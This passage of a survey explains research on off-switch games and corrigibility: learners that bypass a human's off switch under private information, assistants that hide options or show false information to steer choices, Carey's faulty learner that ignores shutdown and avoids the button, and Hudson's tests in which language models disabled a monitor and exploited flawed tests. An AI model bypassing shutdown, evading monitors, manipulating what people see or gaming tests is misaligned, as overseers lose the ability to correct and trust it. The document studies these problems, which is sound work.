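People constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. The theorem applies to them as well, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. A more promising reply is that designers could try to identify these assumptions and build them in. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set would be enough and that data could supply the rest. They describe one early attempt as promising. It starts with a noisily rational model of the human and adjusts it to fit her systematic errors, but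 it still has to assume that she is roughly rational.

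## What happens when the learner and the human see different things

In the original off-switch game, the human knows U, the exact value to her of the action the learner proposes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues need this assumption because their proof relies on her stopping every bad action and no good one. They point out that even a robot that knew her goals exactly might need an off switch, since it could lack some fact she has and choose an action she knows would be disastrous. In their game, the human may know things the learner doesn't, but the learner never has a fact that she lacks. A real assistant, however, may have read thousands of lines of code that she has never opened. Even a perfectly rational human can then stop a good action or approve a bad one because she is missing information.

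### An off-switch game with private information

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each player some private information. The game has four steps:

- Chance draws a state S from a prior that both players know. The state covers the human's preferences as well as facts about the world.
- Each player privately observes something about S.
- The players move as in the original game.
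- Both players receive u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S), usually 0, if it doesn't.

The human is perfectly rational, and consulting her is free. An optimal plan here means an optimal pair of policies.

The following example adapts one of theirs. An assistant has a script that will tidy the human's files. The script is for either the old version of her operating system (L = 0) or the new one (L = 1), and only the learner can tell which. Her computer runs either the old version (h = 0) or the new one (h = 1), and only she can see which. All four combinations are equally likely. A new script fails on an old system and does little harm, but an old script damages a new system:

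| | L = 0 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | +10 | −1 |
| h = 1 | −20 | +10 |

Suppose the learner always defers. If the human has the new system, running the script is worth −5 on average, so she presses the switch. If she has the old one, running the script is worth 4.5, so she lets it run. Always deferring therefore earns 2.25 on average.

The players do better if the learner runs new scripts without asking and defers only on old ones. New scripts then earn 4.5 on average. When the learner defers, the human can work out that the script is old, and she stops it only on the new system, so old scripts earn 5 on average. The whole plan earns 4.75 on average, the most the players can get without sharing what they see. With full sharing they would earn 5.

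| | L=0, h=0 | L=0, h=1 | L=1, h=0 | L=1, h=1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer | +10 | stopped | −1 | stopped | 2.25 |
| Defer only when L = 0 | +10 | stopped | −1 | +10 | 4.75 |
| Share everything | +10 | stopped | stopped | +10 | 5 |

The best plan without sharing therefore bypasses the switch when L = 1 and h = 0, although an informed human would have pressed it. Deferring would not have helped in that case, because the uninformed human would have let the script run. The plan gains her the +10 that she would otherwise have blocked.

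In Garber and colleagues' version, always deferring yields a payoff of 1 and the best plan yields 1.75. The best plan gives the human the highest payoff by definition, but they see reason to worry about it because a payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about. In practice, an observer also can't distinguish a learner that bypasses the switch because it has read the script from one that does so because it has the wrong goal.

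### Better information can mean less deference

Garber and colleagues prove that if the human already knows everything useful that the learner has observed, there is an optimal plan in which the learner always defers to her, even if she doesn't know the full state. The original off-switch game is a special case of this. Conversely, if the learner knows everything useful that the human knows, including her preferences, there is an optimal plan in which it never defers.

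It would seem to follow that a learner defers more when the human is better informed, or when it is less informed itself. Neither is always true. In another of their examples, the script is of type A or type B, and there are three versions of the operating system, with all six combinations equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

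If the human can see only the first digit of the version, the learner defers on both types. The human then allows scripts only on version 2.0, and the plan earns 1. If the human can see the full version number, the learner defers only on type B, and the human presses the switch only on version 1.0. Every script runs except the one worth −5, and the plan earns 1.33. If the learner also deferred on type A, the human could not tell the types apart and would block a good script on version 1.0.

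Taking information from the learner can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues describe a bug-fixing assistant that defers when the code has few or some bugs and acts alone when it has many. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases. Giving either player more information never lowers the payoff of the best plan, but it can make the learner defer more or less often.

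### Limited messages

The obvious remedy is to let the learner tell the human what it has seen. If it can report everything without lowering the payoff, there is again an optimal plan in which it always defers. In the first script example, one bit is enough. But explaining a new script and waiting raises the expected payoff only from 4.5 to 5, so if reading the explanation took human time worth more than 0.5, the learner would do better to run the script.

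A channel that is too small for a full report can make the learner defer less than it would with no channel at all. Suppose the learner sees signal 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the human independently sees a, b, c or d with equal probability. The action is worth:

| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | +20 | −40 | −2 |
| b | −40 | +20 | −2 |
| c | −40 | −40 | +3 |
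| d | +40 | +40 | +20 |

With no messages, the learner always defers, and the human allows the action only when she sees d. The payoff is 7.5. With two possible messages, the best plan uses them to distinguish signal 1 from signal 2, because confusing those two lowers the payoff the most. The learner then acts alone on signal 3, where mistakes matter little. The payoff rises to 9.875, but the learner now defers only half the time. With three messages, it can report exactly which signal it saw, and it always defers again. (This example follows Garber and colleagues' proof but raises one payoff, because with their published numbers a plan that always defers does equally well with two messages.) One can make the fall in deference as large as one likes by making signals 1 and 2 rarer and raising their stakes.

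A designer could avoid these reversals by ranking deference above task reward, as Nayebi (2025) proposes in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. But in the first script example, a learner that always deferred without explaining itself would give up 2.5 units on average.

### When the human doesn't treat a question as a warning

In these plans, the human can learn something from the learner's choice to defer. When the learner asks about a script, the human can conclude that the script is old. She may not think of this, and Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores what the learner's choice implies. Ignoring this makes no difference in the first script example, because she would still press the switch on the new system and approve on the old one.

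Differences in what the learner and the human see matter greatly in an example from *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026). A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grab is worth 430 to her on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a hazard, so she expects to gain 49 and would approve. Asking her carries a penalty of 100. Because the robot expects her to approve, it has no reason to ask, so it makes the grab and topples the stack.

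If the operator understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to her minding the accident. At that probability, a shared understanding of what a question means would be worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 units per proposal. Asking would be worthwhile whenever the probability that she minds exceeds 100/840, or about 12 percent, however rare hazards are. An operator who infers nothing from the question would step in only if her own estimate of the probability of a hazard exceeded 34 percent.

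The accident happens partly because the robot in Tong's game can only act or ask. The learner in the off-switch game could have switched itself off, which would be better than grabbing the item unless the other kind of operator gained more than 840 from the grab.

The operator may learn from experience. When the bracket is broken, 90 percent of grabs drop or topple something. This never happens when the shelf is sound, so one accident is enough to convince her that the bracket is broken. The robot could also ask, even though she will ignore it the first time, because she can stop the next grab if she works out afterwards what the question meant. Tong proves that this policy beats never asking if the probability that she minds exceeds the 12 percent threshold divided by the discount factor. The best combination of asking and learning from accidents is an open problem. The algorithms that Ananthakrishnan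 and colleagues designed for repeated play don't solve it, because they assume that only the human has private information.

### What a press reveals about the reward

Even if the human is perfectly rational, her pressing the off switch no longer proves that the action was bad. Suppose the learner in the first script example always defers to her. If it has a new script and she presses the switch, she must have the new system, so she has stopped an action worth +10.

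A learner that overlooks this can draw the wrong conclusion about her reward. Suppose it considers two rewards equally likely. One is the original table, and under the other she doesn't want her files tidied at all, so running any script is worth −5. The learner proposes a new script, she presses the switch, and the learner later finds out that she has the new system. If it assumes she knew the script was new, it will reason that she would have welcomed a script worth +10 and become certain that she doesn't want her files tidied. But she didn't know the script was new. With the new system, she would have pressed the switch under either reward, so the press doesn't favor either one, and the learner should still give each a probability of 0.5.

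The likelihood of a press therefore has to average over what she might have seen:

P(press | r) = Σ P(o | what the learner saw) · P(press | r, o)

The sum runs over her possible observations o. Her choice depends on the average value of the action given o and whatever she infers from the learner's decision to defer. Before the learner finds out which system she has, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 that she presses under the first reward and 1 under the second. If she presses, the probability that she doesn't want her files tidied rises to 0.67. Not pressing likewise shows only that she approved of what she believed the learner was about to do.

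*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea for ratings. It cites an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people rewarded it because it looked like it was grasping the ball. A learner with an accurate model of their beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping. In the notation used here, the true reward is θᵀφ, but a rating depends on θᵀφ̂, where φ̂ lists the features the human believes were present.

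Even a learner with a perfect model of her beliefs may not recover θ. If, in every video, she believes that the hand either grasped and lifted the ball or did neither, the learner can infer only the sum of the weights for grasping and lifting from her ratings. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity about the reward disappears if every feature list that can occur is a weighted combination of lists she has believed occurred. Nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly, so they also show that a broader model can be enough if it can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building such models from large pretrained networks, but their work is theoretical.

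### Limiting what the human sees

A learner can often influence what the human observes, and sometimes it has reason to show her less. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) extend the cooperative game so that both players see only part of the world. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have the same effects and immediate reward but give her more information. They find three reasons for a learner to interfere even when it shares her goals exactly.

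One reason for an assistant to interfere with what the human sees is to pass on what it knows. Suppose she asks for a list of available versions of some software, and only the assistant knows which ones work on her computer. If it can't send her a message, its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions. Hiding an entry removes information when considered as a single action, but if she knows the policy, she can tell from the shorter list which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy in this way, there is always an optimal plan without it. If the assistant can send unlimited free messages, it doesn't need to hide anything.

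An assistant may also interfere with what she sees to learn her preferences. When she chooses between two similar machines, the assistant learns little from her choice about a preference that matters more for later decisions. It can learn more by making one of them look like a different type of machine. Showing her something false is harder to defend than showing her a shortened list. The assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if she can tell it what she prefers.

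The last reason is that she makes mistakes. In one example, she chooses between two command options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. She would learn which is better and by how much from a full manual, but only which is better from a summary. At β = 1, she gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. Under the exponential choice model, she errs more often when she knows that little is at stake, and with only the summary she can't tell when that is so. The gain is small and depends on that model of error, which Emmons and colleagues did not test with people.

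In a simulated game, the human picks one of five products, each with a value that is the sum of two numbers. She can see the first number for every product the assistant doesn't hide, and the assistant can see the second number for some products. An assistant with no private information did best by hiding nothing, and the more it knew, the more it gained by hiding products. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant's best policy was to hide four of the five products, which effectively made the choice for her.

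Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even where assistants can send text, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. Interference also makes the human's choices harder to interpret. If the assistant hides four of five products and the human picks the one left, the assistant learns almost nothing about what she wants.

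## What happens when the learner's model is wrong

To interpret what the human does, the learner needs a model of how reliably she chooses, what else she could have chosen and what she might care about. A designer supplies this model, and any part of it can be wrong. Some errors don't change what the learner does, but others make it ignore the off switch.

### A wrong value of β

The rationality β enters the likelihood of every kind of feedback, so a wrong value affects them all. How much damage it does depends on how the learner estimates the weights θ. Choices identify only the product of β and θ, and Milli and colleagues show that this protects a maximum-likelihood learner, which picks the θ that best fits the choices. If the learner assumes twice the true β, its estimate of every weight is halved. This doesn't change which action is best, so the learner does what it would have done with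 the right β.

A Bayesian learner can't compensate in this way, because its prior fixes how large θ is likely to be. β determines how quickly the evidence outweighs the prior. Suppose the learner gives reward r₂ a probability of 0.9 and r₁ only 0.1, and the human then twice picks option A, which is 2 units better than the alternative under r₁ and 2 units worse under r₂. With β = 1 the probability of r₁ rises to 0.86, but with β = 0.25 it reaches only 0.23. The two learners would pursue opposite goals after seeing the same choices, whereas a maximum-likelihood learner would settle on r₁ with either β.

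With an off switch, underestimating the human's reliability is more dangerous than overestimating it. The learner that is 98 percent sure of its action defers only to someone who errs less than 3.9 percent of the time. If it thinks a person who errs 1 percent of the time errs 10 percent of the time, it will bypass her.

Milli and colleagues suggest that this robustness may explain why maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which amounts to maximum likelihood with β fixed at 1, works well in practice. But the robustness requires the human to be noisily rational at some β. A learner that combines demonstrations with comparisons also has to get their relative reliability right, because only an error common to both cancels. And if the learner weighs the reward against a fixed penalty, such as one for asking the human a question, the size of θ matters again.

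### Missing and surplus features

A missing feature can distort what the learner infers from any kind of feedback, because the learner has to explain every choice with the features it has. Suppose a gardener has a robot that can measure the length of a route but can't tell flowers from grass. She orders the shorter of two routes except when it crosses a flower bed, which happens 30 percent of the time. The robot sees her choose the shorter route 70 percent of the time and concludes that she likes short routes but often makes mistakes. From then on it always takes the shorter route, even across flower beds that a robot that simply followed her orders would have avoided.

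Milli and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated maximum-likelihood robots with too few features or too many. Robots with missing features attributed orders they couldn't explain to human error, so they were less obedient than they would have been with the right features, and some earned less than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features could find weights that justified almost any order, so they were more obedient than they needed to be. They still beat blind obedience, and eventually reached the maximum possible advantage as further orders gradually taught them that the irrelevant features didn't matter. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards giving the robot more features.

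They also propose a way for the robot to notice that features are missing. A maximum-likelihood robot obeys the first order it receives as long as some weights would make that order the best action. So the robot follows its first ten orders, even when it estimates that another action is better, and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it been the only order. A robot with the right features nearly always would have. If the robot would have disobeyed too many of them, it obeys all later orders. In the simulations, this check raised the reward of robots with missing features and left the reward of the others unchanged.

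The check needs many more actions than features. A robot with one feature can justify at most two of ten actions, the one with the highest value of that feature and the one with the lowest. With nine features and ten randomly drawn actions, each action is the best choice under some set of weights, so the robot could never discover that a tenth feature was missing. The gardener's orders would also pass the check. She has only two routes to choose from, so each order makes sense by itself, and the evidence of a missing feature is in how her orders vary.

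### A wrong option set

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines a learner that is wrong about which options the human could have chosen. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. This error is a greater risk when learning from demonstrations, corrections and proxy rewards than from comparisons, where the learner itself presents the options.

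Freedman and colleagues classify the errors by how the learner's assumed set of options relates to the human's real set, and by whether the best option across both sets was available to her. They tested each class with simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds containing lava, where the human always gave the best demonstration in her real set. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a learner that knew her real options, so negative regret means that the error happened to help.

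| Class | Was the best option available to her? | Learner's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Part of hers | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Hers and more | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Partly overlaps hers | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Hers and more | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Partly overlaps hers | 2.06 |

The first two figures mirror each other because exchanging the two sets turns an A1 error into an A2 error. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if the human would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely in either order. In class A2, the learner wrongly assumes that the human rejected options she never considered, but it still concludes correctly that her choice was better than those options.

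In class B3 the learner can come to believe the reverse of the truth. Suppose the delivery robot's owner knows only two routes, one across three squares of grass and one across four, and takes the first because she dislikes grass. The robot assumes that she chose among routes with three squares, one square and none. If it initially thought she was equally likely to gain or lose 1 unit per square, then with β = 1 it becomes 96 percent sure that she likes grass. Had it known her real options, it would have been 73 percent sure that she dislikes it. Adding the four-square route to the assumed set would only reduce its confidence that she likes grass to 88 percent.

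The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong option set usually made no difference to what the learner did. The high average for B3 comes from a few of its 24 runs, the worst of which lost 24.7 units.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a large assumed set, which makes B3 errors rarer. One of their examples shows the limits of this advice. A human who hears the word "goal" may consider only routes that end there, even if each of them crosses lava. Because the learner's set also contained a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, the learner inferred that the human had rejected this route. It therefore learned a badly wrong reward and lost 0.67 units.

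### Proxies when no candidate fits

Inverse reward design helps only if one of the candidate rewards is close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot in Lavaland that sees each terrain as a mixture of red, green and blue. Probably no reward that is a weighted sum of the three colours would come close to what the designer wants.

The robot can't easily detect this failure, because its candidate reward functions may all give the same wrong value. Orange lies exactly halfway between red and yellow, so under any linear reward an orange square is worth the average of a red one and a yellow one. Suppose the training environment has red flower beds, worth −4 to the designer, and yellow sand, worth 0. Every candidate that gets these two right assigns −2 to an orange square. In deployment the robot comes to a patch of glowing orange embers, and crossing one square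 of them would save five steps, each worth −1. Every candidate gives crossing a net gain of 3, so the robot crosses even if it plans for the worst case among them.

In the Lavaland experiments with 50 numbers per square, the robot was cautious because the candidate reward functions assigned lava different rewards. With three colours, they may all assign it the same reward. A posterior measures uncertainty only among the candidates, so it can be narrow even when all of them are wrong.

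### A sign error and an off switch

The off-switch theorem has the same weakness. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs a game in which the learner is properly uncertain about θ but may have the wrong formula for turning θ into a reward. The parameter is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ. The human orders one of them, and the learner decides what to do, assuming that she almost always orders the best action. There is a 0.1 probability that the programmer has made a sign error, in which case the learner values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

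| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty learner values it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty learner prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so no order changes its choice. In half of the faulty cases, or 5 percent of all cases, θ is 1 and the human loses 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Everything else adds at most 1.45, so the game is worth −1.05 at best.

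An off switch makes no difference if the learner decides whether to obey it. The learner is uncertain about θ, but it assigns zero probability to the risky action being worse than shutting down. In the off-switch game, this means L is zero, so the learner expects to gain nothing by deferring.

Suppose the programmer hard-codes the shutdown, so that the learner always stops if she orders it to after it has started the risky action. She can then order the safe action every time and shut the learner down if it starts the risky one. A working learner earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the expected value is 0.9. If she also ordered the risky action whenever θ was 0, the expected value would rise to 1.45.

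The benefit vanishes if the learner finds a route to the risky outcome that avoids the point where she can shut it down. The faulty learner takes that route to avoid being stopped by one of her occasional mistaken orders. Carey tries two repairs. The first attaches a large reward to shutting down. The faulty learner then accepts shutdown, but so does the working one, and the game is worth nothing. The second makes shutting down worth exactly what the learner would expect from carrying on once it reaches the button. This makes the learner indifferent to being shut down there, but it still avoids the button if doing so brings even a slight benefit, such as being able to use the button's parts for something else.

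Carey chose these numbers to make the game a losing one. If sign errors occurred only 1 percent of the time, the game would be worth about 1.2 without any hard-coding, but the human's orders still wouldn't reduce the loss when an error did occur. Carey adds that a wrong prior could cause the same failure, and that a wrong discount rate could cause a related one.

### How small errors become large ones

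A sign error is a gross mistake. Whether small mistakes have small effects depends partly on how much the evidence leaves open about the reward even when the learner's model is right. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much stays open for a learner with unlimited data. They describe the changes to a reward that would leave the data the same.

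A learner can infer more from noisy choices than from perfect ones. When a perfectly rational human compares trajectories, her choices show only which is better. If she instead follows the exponential choice model, the frequency of her mistakes also shows how much better it is, and unlimited comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour identify the reward of every possible step. But if her errors follow some other pattern, the learner will misjudge the sizes of the differences in reward.

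Most of the remaining ambiguity does no harm if the learner only has to act well in the environment where it learned, but it can matter a great deal in other environments. Suppose a robot learned on a pavement where it slips on ice 10 percent of the time, and the human is indifferent between crossing the ice and going round. She might value a safe crossing at +1 and a slip at −9, or both at 0, or a safe crossing at −1 and a slip at +9. All three give crossing an average value of zero, so the robot can't tell from her behaviour which is right. On a pavement where the robot slips half the time, crossing is worth −4, 0 or +4 respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's consequences differ between two environments, behaviour in the first doesn't limit what that action could be worth in the second. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, as they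 do here.

Skalse and Abate (2024) study the effect of small errors in the learner's model of the human in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the error in a learned reward by how differently it ranks policies from the true reward, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the reverse. A wrong β causes no error on this scale, which agrees with the result of Milli and colleagues. But if the learner is wrong about the discount factor, or about how likely an action is to lead to each state, the error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, however small the mistake.

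A small error in the discount factor γ can have a large effect because some changes to a reward leave behaviour unchanged only at one value of γ. One such change adds γΦ(s′) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ and subtracts Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel, except for an amount fixed by the starting state, so the human behaves as before. If her discount factor is 0.99 but the learner assumes 0.98, the terms no longer cancel, and 0.01 × Φ(s′) is left over at each step. That is 10 units per step when Φ is 1,000, and Φ can be arbitrarily large.

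Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. A human with β = 1 picks option A over option B 50.25 percent of the time if A is better by 0.01 units, and 49.75 percent of the time if B is better by the same amount. A learner whose record of her choices is off by half a percentage point could therefore get the ranking backwards. Skalse and Abate prove that such reversals are possible under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the exponential model.

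They regard this as a serious challenge to inferring people's preferences from their behavior. Their theorems are about guarantees, though, and don't show that large errors are typical. The measure also ignores how much is at stake. In the last example it counts the learner's ranking as completely wrong, although the mistake loses the human only 0.01 units per choice. The result about discounting relies on allowing rewards with an enormous Φ. A designer could exclude these by restricting the candidate rewards, but she would risk excluding the true reward too, which is why Milli and colleagues recommend more features.

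### Broader hypotheses and tests for misfit

A designer can easily guard against any particular error they have anticipated. If Carey's faulty learner had given a 2 percent probability to its formula having the wrong sign, and expected a mistaken shutdown order 1 percent of the time, an order to shut down would have been enough to stop it. Carey objects that the learner would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Reasoning about every possible world and every possible set of values is computationally infeasible, so real systems will rely on approximations, each of which could introduce another error.

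Designers can also improve the model of the human. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers either add detail to it by hand or learn it from data. Adding detail by hand captures only the biases someone has identified. Learning the model from behaviour is difficult because, as Armstrong and Mindermann noted, the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and biases.

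A learner that can't be given the right model might still detect that its model is wrong. The clearest sign is a choice that the learner thought impossible, such as a demonstration outside its assumed option set, and Freedman and colleagues recommend falling back on a safe policy when this happens. The check over the first ten orders tests for a subtler sign, but it would miss an error that Carey describes. Suppose the learner treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, which it always carries out in the bad way. The human keeps ordering the good action, and the learner predicts every order correctly. When the trial period ends, it starts doing the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the learner will ignore every later instruction to shut down, even though its model passes the check perfectly.

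A learner that tests its model for misfit also needs something to do when the model fails the test. Milli and colleagues give it a fixed rule, which is to obey every order regardless of what it believes about the human's reward. This gives up the chance to correct the human's mistakes and assumes that obeying is safe.

### Making shutdown a separate priority

Carey wants a rule of this kind to control shutdown from the start. The rule would be in a module small enough for programmers to verify, work even when the rest of the system is full of errors, and give the learner no incentive to remove it. Recent designs pursue this aim in different ways.

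Nayebi gives the learner five separate utilities, which reward it, in order of priority, for waiting for the human's approval, keeping the off switch within her reach, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no amount of task reward can make up for a failure to wait. Carey's sign error in the task reward would therefore do no harm as long as the human pressed the switch. If the learner has to learn the utilities from data, it may act without approval, lie or do something irreversible, but the probability of this in a single round is at most proportional to its learning and planning errors.

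Nayebi extends this guarantee to many rounds, but under a condition that few useful learners would meet. Each safety margin between the weights must exceed a quantity that grows with the discount factor. Given how he defines the margins, this is possible only if the discount factor is below 1/9, so the learner hardly looks ahead. The design also makes the learner wait for approval at every step, even when the human knows little about the matter. Nayebi proves that a learner can meet all the shutdown requirements and still leave the human worse off, so his result on net benefit assumes that the human stops every action with a negative expected value. A sign error in the first utility, the one for waiting, would be as bad as the sign error in Carey's game.

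Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a way to modify almost any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown and other changes to its goal. The agent is given the ability to refuse such changes without penalty. When it picks an action, it immediately receives a reward equal to the value it predicts the action would have under the original goal if it refused all changes, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. Suppose that walking straight to a target is worth 10, and that a detour to disable the shutdown signal first would reduce this to 9. The detour gains the agent nothing, because it could have refused the signal without penalty. Walking straight there and accepting shutdown is worth 10 plus the bonus, so it is the best choice.

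Hudson proves that the modified goal leads to the same performance as the original until someone requests a change. He tested the modified goal on three language models by describing it in their instructions. The models had programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to do this. When they could disable the monitor, models with the original goal did so 73 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for models with the modified goal. Both groups exploited the tests in about 90 percent of cases, so accepting shutdown did not improve the models' behavior before shutdown.

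Hudson acknowledges that an agent of this kind may do significant damage before anyone asks it to stop, and that it may block a shutdown as a side effect. This happens in Carey's last variant, where the modified agent still bypasses the button if doing so brings a small separate benefit. The agent also treats a shutdown as an instruction and has no built-in reason to learn from it, so it gives up the evidence about the human's reward that makes a press valuable to a learner in the off-switch game.

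A third approach gives up more performance. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses agents that Carissa Cullen, Elliott Thornley and colleagues trained to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they have no reason to prolong their own operation. Such an agent chooses at random how long to run and then does as well as it can in that time. If a short run would collect 1 coin and a long one 100, it collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Lengthening the long run can make this loss arbitrarily large. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax.

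Thorstad doubts that a separate shutdown rule is worth the lost performance, because he thinks the reasoning behind the off-switch game is mostly sound. He sees a large gap between an agent that sometimes misjudges what people want and one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Carey's faulty learner does go that far, even though it tries to serve the human and believes that her orders are informative, because none of the rewards it considers would make stopping the right response. How much performance to give up for a separate shutdown rule therefore depends on how often real systems will contain errors of this kind. Carey's figure of 10 percent is an assumption, and Thorstad doesn't offer an estimate.
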